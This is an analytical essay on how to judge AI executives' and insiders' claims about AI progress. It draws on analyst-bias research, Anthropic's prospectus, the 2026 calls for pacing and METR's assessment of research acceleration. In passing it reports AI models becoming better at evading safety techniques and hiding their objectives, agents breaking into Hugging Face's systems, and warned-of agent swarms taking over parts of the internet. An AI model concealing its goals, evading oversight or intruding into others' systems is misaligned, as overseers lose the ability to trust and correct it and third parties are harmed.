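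Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman compared the two groups in *Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (2007). They tracked recommendations from February 1996 to June 2003 and adjusted the returns for general market movements. Shares that independent firms rated "buy" did better than those the banks rated "buy" by almost 8 percentage points a year. Shares that the banks rated "hold" or "sell" did worse than those the independent firms rated the same way, by about 4.5 points a year. This fits the cheap-talk example, where the message the speaker would rather not send is the more informative one.

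The banks' "buy" advice lagged mostly after the Nasdaq stock index peaked in March 2000, when the gap exceeded 17 percentage points a year. Barber and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to downgrade companies whose prospects had worsened. If lab leaders behave similarly, their optimism could be harmless during a boom and most misleading just after a slowdown begins.

An earlier study, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), compared "buy" recommendations for companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. After adjusting for the market, share prices rose by about 2.7% when the recommendation came from a bank that had managed the company's share sale, and by 4.4% when it came from another firm. Investors therefore discounted the managing banks' advice, but not by enough, because the shares those banks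 recommended also did worse afterwards.

Both findings have an innocent explanation, which is that the bank that wins a company's business may be the one whose analysts already liked it most. In Barfield's article, Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University makes the same point about AI. He says people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies pursuing them. Their public optimism would then be sincere, but their views would still be a biased sample of expert opinion.

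In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar found a way to tell the two explanations apart. Analysts issue recommendations, which small investors tend to follow, and numerical earnings forecasts, which matter more to professionals. An analyst who is honestly too optimistic should be so in both, while one trying to increase sales to small investors has reason to inflate only the recommendation. They found many cases of the second pattern, especially where analysts had conflicts of interest. Comparing what someone tells different audiences can therefore reveal more than examining any one statement.

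Sincerity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers every quarter for a decade to forecast the next year's return on the American stock market. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013) analyzes more than 13,300 of these forecasts, each with a range meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 36% of the time. The executives had little to gain by misleading an academic survey, so most of the error was probably honest overconfidence. Those who gave the narrowest ranges also tended to run companies that invested and borrowed more. When a lab chief sounds very sure of a date, a reader should allow for a wider range of dates before considering motives.

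### How the law rewards vagueness and warnings

American securities law makes specific statements riskier than vague ones. Investors can sue over a false statement that matters to a company's value, including one made on a podcast, if they can show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless. But courts regularly dismiss claims based on "puffery", meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that JPMorgan Chase's statements about its integrity and disciplined risk management were puffery. An executive who says that progress will be astonishing is therefore legally safer than one who names a benchmark score and a date. This gives executives a reason to make vague remarks, which are the hardest to turn into forecasts.

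The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a "safe harbour" that protects listed companies from private lawsuits over predictions. It applies if the company labels the prediction as a forward-looking statement and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove the speaker knew it was false. It doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under a stricter law from 1933, buyers can sue the company without proving intent if the IPO prospectus contains an important false statement or leaves out something important.

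Companies respond by saying less. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It wrote that the offering would depend on market conditions "and other factors", and cited the rule that permitted the notice. Before the full prospectus became public, The State of AI, a little-known newsletter, argued that candour about AI's dangers had so far been free and was "about to acquire a price".

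In a prospectus, a company risks fairly little by including a warning and much more by making a specific factual boast. It gets into trouble for leaving out a risk, but seldom for listing too many. Courts have also long held that specific warnings can protect the predictions printed beside them. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. In an interview, a warning is usually riskier for the company than a boast.

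### Anthropic's prospectus beside its executives' interviews

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Amodei had by then been describing the pace of AI in public for years, so his statements can be compared with the prospectus in a version of Malmendier and Shanthikumar's test.

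Amodei's public statements about the pace of AI progress match what Anthropic tells investors. In 2025 he called himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast", and in 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace". Anthropic's prospectus presents rapid progress as a risk. The company warns that because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors, a line quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Both warnings assume that capabilities will keep growing.

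The two versions also agree that revenue growth will slow. Amodei guessed in February that it would ease, and the prospectus warns that revenue will not "continue to grow at comparable rates", as International Business Times reports in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. By then, quarterly growth had already dropped from 145% to 45%. Slower sales growth needn't mean slower technical progress, as explained in the first section.

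The language differs more on danger. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the prospectus, but no probability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and played the danger down "quite a lot". The missing probability is weak evidence that Amodei exaggerates in interviews, or that his lawyers removed a number no court could evaluate.

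Some admissions in the prospectus are more useful because they are specific and unflattering. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". The admission doesn't make the product more attractive, and a general warning about rogue AI would have given Anthropic much of the same legal protection.

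Financial commitments are stronger evidence than any of these statements. Since late 2025 Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, most of it regardless of how the business performs. A company that privately expected progress to stall would be unlikely to sign such contracts. The contracts don't prove that its leaders are right, and they are weaker evidence of what the leaders believe than the sum suggests, because shareholders and creditors will bear most of the loss if the bet fails, while the founders stand to gain enormously if it succeeds.

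Critics also look for what a prospectus leaves out. In SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), the guest columnist Jason Bloomberg counts 88 risk factors and objects that none explicitly mentions "diseconomies of scale", or unit costs that rise as a company grows. He thinks AI companies will face them, unlike cloud computing companies. Anthropic's accounts so far provide little evidence for this. Its spending on computing power fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. But the same article reports that Anthropic is paying more for scarce computing power, so the trend could reverse.

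### Who gained from the calls for pacing in September 2026

In his September 12 essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for safety work. He also warned that within six to twelve months AI could direct swarms of agents able to take over large parts of the internet. Anthropic immediately committed to one step, giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops like those of employees.

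Huamani (2026) collects the replies in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Altman agreed and adopted the evaluators, but said progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but wanted to work through the details. Huang said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each lab to take its own precautions, and argued that "significant liability" already gave them a reason to be careful.

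People have read the calls for pacing as sincere alarm, as advertising for powerful products, and as an attempt to hold rivals back. An executive can have all three motives, but each reading leads to different expectations.

If the alarm is sincere, leaders should make sacrifices they could have avoided, and some did. Business Standard reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling in August, after its agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and delayed parts of its Astra model. In late September it held back another new model that had done poorly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a petition urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI, as Axios reports in *AI labs face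 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton went further and resigned from Anthropic.

Anthropic's own conduct is harder to interpret. Amodei had asked for a collective slowdown, yet Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, soon after the essay, a contrast that Business Today points out in *Anthropic IPO*. A hypocrite would have done this, but so would a sincere person in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be safer slowing down together but anyone who slows down alone loses. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic says it won't pace itself alone, apart from the evaluators. The release is therefore weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity and better evidence about whether a voluntary slowdown is likely.

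The advertising theory predates the September calls. In 2025, Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt argued that companies talk about danger to make people dependent on them, by implying that only the maker of something so powerful can be trusted to run it. The timing in September gives this some support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a "generational leap", announced an automated research intern, and revealed a proof of one of mathematics' most famous open problems, all within a week of its chief scientist's warning about racing ahead. But a warning meant as an advertisement should emphasise what models can do and omit what the lab can't control. The break-ins at other companies fit this poorly, although they do show the models' abilities, and Anthropic's admission about measuring alignment fits even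 less well.

The theory about rivals is the hardest to test because a lab could benefit from a slowdown whether it is ahead or needs time to catch up. Anthropic was under pressure in September because its growth had slowed and OpenAI had just released Astra. Mowshowitz judged that Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic back in front, yet Amodei asked for legal speed limits again in November. This counts somewhat against the idea that he only wanted time to catch up. The details of a proposed rule would be a better test. If a company supports a limit that would stop its own next model before anyone else's, competitive advantage is a poor explanation for its support.

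Lobbying is another way to test a company's public statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. Its lobbying is still the strongest evidence against taking its support for regulation at face value, because companies have the most reason to oppose a rule when it is about to apply to them.

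Musk's motives are mixed. His company competes with Anthropic, but SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month, under a deal Anthropic can end with 90 days' notice from early 2027. A slowdown might both hurt a rival and lose him a customer. He also proposed that competitors review one another's models before release, which would give his engineers an early look at rivals' work.

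Huang and Zuckerberg had motives too. Nvidia sells the chips that labs train on, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. We would expect a chip seller to object to pacing whether or not it is wise, so Huang's objection should hardly change readers' minds. Zuckerberg's argument about liability doesn't depend on his word, so readers can judge it on its merits. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the damage from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover.

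The evidence favours the view that many of the staff and at least some of the leaders were sincerely alarmed but unwilling to sacrifice much by acting alone. Sincerity matters for the forecast because Amodei claimed in his essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. That claim deserves some weight if he was sincerely alarmed, though less than METR's later look at Anthropic's internal data, and very little if the essay was an advertisement. None of the objections in Huamani's account disputes the claim, and Huang, who opposed the slowdown, had himself invoked the arrival of AGI that month.

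### A motive does not make a claim false

Executives can profit from a claim that is true, so pointing out that they own shares does not refute it. Their motive affects how much weight to give their word as evidence, but it has no effect on whether the claim is true.

In the example of the lab chief's denial, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the reader's estimate barely moved, and it did not move towards a slowdown. Many people who dismiss a remark as hype mistakenly end up more sceptical than they were before they heard it.

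Motives also matter less when the speaker provides evidence that others can check. People can read audited accounts without trusting Anthropic's founders, or run a proof through a computer checker without trusting OpenAI. Discounting is appropriate for claims that rest on the speaker's word, such as how a secret training run is going.

The discount for self-interest has to apply to everyone, including critics of the labs. Marcus has warned since 2022 that AI progress would hit a wall, and his reputation and newsletter audience depend partly on AI companies falling short. In Marcus (2026), *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO*, he tells readers that he wouldn't buy the shares, as anyone who knew his record would expect. His concession that the amended prospectus is "candid about the issues, to some degree" is more informative, because it goes against his own interest.

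## What people inside the labs know that outsiders do not

People at a frontier lab see evidence that nobody else has, such as the progress of a secret training run, and a lab chief who says the run is going well may be right. Readers who ignore everything insiders say because they are selling something will also ignore that evidence. Its value depends on what the insiders can see and how soon everyone else sees it.

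### How far ahead insiders can see

Insiders' most useful advantage is access to finished models that the public can't use yet. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months its staff were testing a model far better than anything outsiders could try. Such gaps still exist. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in its account of the company. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on August 14 and said it had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

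Researchers get earlier hints from a model still in training by watching its loss fall. They can also get a good estimate of the final loss before an expensive run begins by fitting a scaling law to much smaller runs. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Outsiders may never hear about failed runs. Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, then shelved it without an announcement to concentrate on the next generation. CzechCrunch's *Google po odmlce vrací úder, jeho nová AI má rozdrtit i ChatGPT*, citing Bloomberg, gives analysts' estimate that Google spent about $400 million training it. That account appeared around the launch of Gemini 4 Argon in October, some four months after the missed date. Labs tend to announce only their successes, so the public record makes progress look smoother than it is. But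 an abandoned model is poor evidence of a technical limit by itself, and Google was selling a stronger model by the autumn.

Insiders also know which research is working before it reaches a product. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said the gains in Gemini 4 came largely from bets the lab had made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Companies plan their computing power further ahead, because they have to order chips and data centres well before they can use them. But these plans are hard to hide, and Anthropic describes its own in its public prospectus.

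The head starts below are rough estimates based on these examples.

| What insiders see | Head start | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model that the lab hasn't released | One to seven months | How much better the next one will be |
| The loss of a model in training | A few months more | Which abilities will come with it |
| Research that is starting to work | About half a year | Whether it will work at a larger scale |
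| An abandoned model | About four months in Google's case, sometimes for ever | Whether the method was at fault |
| Orders for chips and data centres | One to three years | What the extra computing power will achieve |

### The argument against deferring to insiders

In December 2024, a few weeks after the first reports that scaling had hit a wall, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Is AI progress slowing down?* with Benedikt Ströbl. They argued that the public should stop deferring to industry leaders. They accepted that insiders have private information, such as the performance of unreleased models, but thought it put them a few months ahead at most. Several companies were close to the frontier and some published their models and methods, so no lab could stay far ahead of public knowledge. Knowing something a few months early does little to improve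 a forecast about the next three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that the labs' secrets were as revealing as insiders implied. People at the labs had long hinted that outsiders would be alarmed if they knew what went on inside, but the whistleblowers who came forward turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor weren't impressed by insiders' technical skill either, since universities have plenty of it and most forecasts of AI progress just extend a trend. Business and social conditions matter at least as much, and engineers tend to overlook them, as years of overconfident predictions about self-driving cars showed. Insiders also have a commercial interest in what they predict, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered a good reason to give them less weight than other people.

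The claim about a few months fits most of the table, but it leaves out the possibility that insiders might learn that the pace itself has changed. Suppose AI improves by one unit a year, so a three-year forecast is three units. Seeing four months ahead reveals only a third of a unit, while learning that the pace has doubled raises the forecast to six. Such a discovery would be far more useful to a forecaster than an early look at one model, and in 2026 METR found evidence of one at Anthropic.

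### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, at the company's invitation, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any increase was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, as noted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

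Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of pretraining and RL, figures for training compute, counts of staff and code, internal surveys and the forecast for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speed-up met often with METR staff. Anthropic refused to share relevant data in a few cases. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of these terms in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement).

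The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's combined score from many benchmarks. METR found that since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that they measure the wrong thing.

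METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, nearly every version still gave a pace about twice as fast. She thinks the best objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and runs like that usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Treating the jump separately leaves a trend only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Ord's figure falls just outside METR's confidence interval, but that hardly counts against it, because he fits a different shape to the same scores.

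Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller compared with other developers' models than with its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If it was catching up, some of the doubling is specific to Anthropic and is weaker evidence about the frontier as a whole. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

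METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so compute couldn't explain the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. There is little published evidence for that number. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and researchers said Claude helped them a great deal. One said that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. But METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is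 weaker evidence that AI use caused the acceleration.

METR saw no serious bottleneck that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view had changed several times as new information came in.

The full report was about 100 pages long. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal,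 and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but readers can't check it, so they have to decide how far to trust METR. In METR's favour, its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, by Mowshowitz's account, so they changed their minds when they saw the data. They had also publicly criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report. But Anthropic chose to invite them, kept some data back and was about to sell shares to investors who would probably like the headline figure, though McCandlish says the work was arranged earlier in the year. We put more weight on METR's claim of a doubling than on the same claim from an Anthropic executive, and treat the 80% as an informed guess.

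### When a company understates its progress

Anthropic had published its view of the same question on August 14, in a risk report covering the period up to July 15. It wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had yet doubled the speed of the work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less confident in this view than before, because models were scoring near the top of its best tests, which could no longer be used to distinguish between them.

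The report also had a private version. In a second report, published on November 5, METR compared the two versions, along with other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it. METR could not give more detailed estimates because of the redactions.

The difference matters because Anthropic planned to have much stronger protection against theft, and to monitor everything that happened in its AI development, once AI had doubled the pace of its research progress. In August it put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement, but so is 1.1, and few readers would have guessed how close the company was to its threshold.

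Anthropic's current pace can also be compared with either its pace before October 2025 or the pace it would have now without AI, and the two are easy to confuse. By METR's figures, Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without it, so AI makes the company about 1.6 times faster. Anthropic could then truthfully write that AI had not doubled its speed, even though its pace had nearly doubled in a year. This may explain some of the gap, but METR had read both versions and still thought the public one was too low.

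Anthropic had an incentive to give a low estimate, since admitting that it had reached the threshold would have obliged it to take expensive measures. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that progress was speeding up while the company was writing, so any report with a July cutoff would soon be out of date. Its later public estimates also rose. The system card (a technical document published with a new model) for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. After METR's report, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold.

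Nothing here proves that Anthropic meant to mislead. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the August document for revealing a lot that the company didn't have to disclose. But a lab's public statements can understate progress as well as overstate it. The company benefits from describing its progress as fast when it talks to investors, and as slow when fast progress would trigger its own safety rules. A reader who automatically marks down every claim by a lab would have lowered the August estimate and ended up further from the truth.

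### What Narayanan and Kapoor got right

In 2026, private information revealed that progress had sped up. After METR's report, the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out that Anthropic's public models alone showed a jump at Mythos but an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the acceleration became clear when the unreleased models were added. He also roughly estimated that labs run their models with 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do, so insiders have seen models do things that the public hasn't, even when both have the same model.

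Some well-informed outsiders misjudged the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously mistaken. Mowshowitz points out that people with access to secret information had been telling everyone for months that progress was accelerating, and he wonders why so few believed them. Outsiders probably doubted them because people at AI companies had sounded just as excited in years when progress did not speed up.

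Yet the insiders' lead was short, because Anthropic published its figure of 1.7 before METR's report appeared, and Tadepalli could check part of the result with public data. Insiders knew how fast models were improving in October 2026, but not whether that rate would last until 2029. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the insiders' information and still disagreed among themselves. So Narayanan and Kapoor's advice holds up well for forecasts several years ahead, but badly for the present pace, where insiders had seen something important that most outsiders missed.

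### Why METR gave little weight to staff polls

Anthropic's employees described much more dramatic progress than the benchmark scores showed. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

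METR called the polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a person who gets more done does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four planning, meeting colleagues and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, it takes 20 minutes and the whole day's work takes four hours and 20 minutes, so the researcher is about 1.8 times faster overall. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. If everyone's experiments need the same chips, the company speeds up by less than its researchers do.

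People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on some tasks with AI tools and on others without. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. This suggests that Anthropic's staff can't measure the effect by feel, though it doesn't mean AI slows them down, because the tools are far better now. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse answer options and the way it framed its questions.

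Other internal figures have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good as before, all the standard economic models imply that a researcher's total output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one, since AI can write long code as easily as short.

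Anthropic had earlier reported that staff felt four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this literally to mean that the company would be indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee do all their work, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. It judged the claim very unlikely on that reading. METR's later finding doesn't settle the argument, because it measured how fast the models improved, not how much each employee achieved.

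The polls can still be useful for comparisons over time. If the same people answer the same carelessly worded question twice and the second answer is double the first, something has probably changed, even if neither number is reliable on its own.

### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's interview

Three weeks before METR published its findings, Google DeepMind gave a very different account of itself. Its safety report on Argon, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was the company's first to assess how far it had automated its own AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company's explanation that capabilities were advancing quickly and that managing the risks required more openness. The company had found no significant end-to-end speed-up of research and rated the risk as low so far.

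iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the details in Russian. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but AI agents handled only 11.9% of code changes on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. Argon solved about half the tasks in an internal test of research ability. An index of 92 benchmarks that Google tracks had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

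"Not significant" means that the data are too noisy to rule out no change, so the rate may still have changed. The newer rate is about 1.3 times the older one, which is also the lower figure that METR said would not surprise it at Anthropic. Google's conclusion also drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. If polls of Anthropic's staff are weak evidence for a large speed-up, this survey is also weak evidence against one, and the counts of code changes deserve more weight.

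The findings at Google and Anthropic are compatible because they describe different companies, and Google seems to have automated less of its research. Google had also trailed its rivals in programming throughout the summer.

Kavukcuoglu's interview with the Financial Times, published on November 29, is harder to reconcile with his own lab's report. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and linked it to the faster release schedule. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that he also credited it with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities.

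AI can be a major factor in progress without making progress any faster. If research problems get harder every year, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The interview also came about six weeks after the report and covered three Gemini 4 models besides Argon, so the situation may have changed. The two accounts still differ on Argon, whose score was above the trend. In October, the company attributed that score to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI, but in November, Kavukcuoglu gave AI part of the credit for the whole Gemini 4 family.

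The report and the interview also had different audiences. The report was about safety, where a finding of rapid self-improvement would be unwelcome. The interview came a month after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day, as investors worried about its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in a year. As Xataka points out, Kavukcuoglu gave no details of how Google uses self-improvement. His remark is therefore only a weak reason to depart from the October figures, which are consistent with a modest speed-up but don't establish one.

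Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also sounded more excited than the company's report. In the same week that Google released Argon to the public, he said the company was starting to get onto the path of recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, some employees who used Argon were telling Bloomberg that it struggled with real programming. People inside one company can disagree about the same model, so claims attributed to "insiders" are a poor guide to what the company knows.

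### Questions to ask about private knowledge

In his September essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki argued against scaling at full speed. His argument depended on a forecast that models would soon be much more capable, which rested partly on results OpenAI hadn't published. As often happens, readers couldn't check the results when the essay appeared, or tell whether another scientist would have drawn the same conclusion from them. Some evidence followed within a week, when GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's new mathematical proof came out. Pachocki presumably knew about both when he wrote the essay. OpenAI also published its loss data in November.

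A few questions help to separate a speaker who has seen something from one who is only hinting at it:

1. What exactly did the speaker see? A test score for a finished model is an observation. "If you knew what I know" could refer to anything, including a rumour in the canteen.
2. When will other people be able to see it? A speaker who expects a release within months is taking a risk with their reputation. One whose evidence will stay secret for ever is not.
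3. Does the forecast reach further than the information? An unreleased model can support a claim about next spring, but it is little help with 2035.
4. Has anyone independent seen the same evidence, and were they free to disagree in public?
5. Do colleagues with the same access agree?
6. Would the company have spoken up if the results had been bad?

METR's assessment does well on the fourth question, even with most of the evidence removed. Kavukcuoglu's interview does badly on the first. Pachocki's essay also did badly on the first question and better on the second, which was a reason to take it seriously but wait a few weeks before changing an estimate much.

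The third question helps in judging a forecast from that October. iXBT reports that specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin in 3 to 12 months, or possibly sooner, unless governments intervened to slow it. Unreleased models and current experiments let the specialists see about as far ahead as the early part of that range. The later part depends more on extending a trend, which outsiders can do as well. The forecast also needs a definition of "full", since Anthropic's models were already doing a quarter of the company's research under supervision. With a written definition, anyone could check by October 2027 whether the specialists were right.

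## Scoring past predictions by executives, critics and investors

Nobody can score the specialists' forecast about full recursive self-improvement before late 2027, but the deadlines for many older AI predictions have passed. A speaker's record should affect how much weight their next forecast gets. However, most published records include only the predictions their compilers remembered, and people remember spectacular mistakes best.

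### How to keep a fair scorecard

The compiler should choose the speakers and the period before looking at any outcomes, then record every prediction with a date in the interviews, essays and posts from that period, including the dull ones. Each prediction needs a written criterion for whether it came true, preferably from someone who doesn't yet know the outcome. Predictions that haven't come due stay on the list as pending. A forecast that a speaker repeats at three conferences counts once, unless its date or wording changed.

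Probability, direction and lateness need separate scores, because a speaker can do well on one and badly on another. The Brier score covers probability. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so anyone with a higher average would have done better by doing that.

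The Brier score also penalises exaggeration. Suppose an executive believes a target has a 70% chance of being met. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 95% to impress investors, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27.

Direction is simpler to score. The scorer checks whether things moved the way the speaker said and, if the forecast was wrong, whether the speaker expected too much or too little.

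The lateness ratio is the time an event took divided by the time the speaker allowed for it. A forecast for six months that comes true after 18 has a ratio of 3, and an event that takes half the expected time has a ratio of 0.5. If the event hasn't happened yet, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum ratio, which rises every month. The geometric mean is the best way to average several ratios, because a 2 and a 0.5 then average to 1.

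A forecast from 2024 shows why the scores should stay separate. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, during 2025. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, marked this false, which gives it a Brier score of 0.36. Axios reports that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven. The forecast still failed, but McLau's date was about eight months too early for an event that had seemed far-fetched when he predicted it.

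### Amodei's forecast about code

On March 10, 2025, Amodei told an audience in Washington that he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The six months ended on September 10, 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant.

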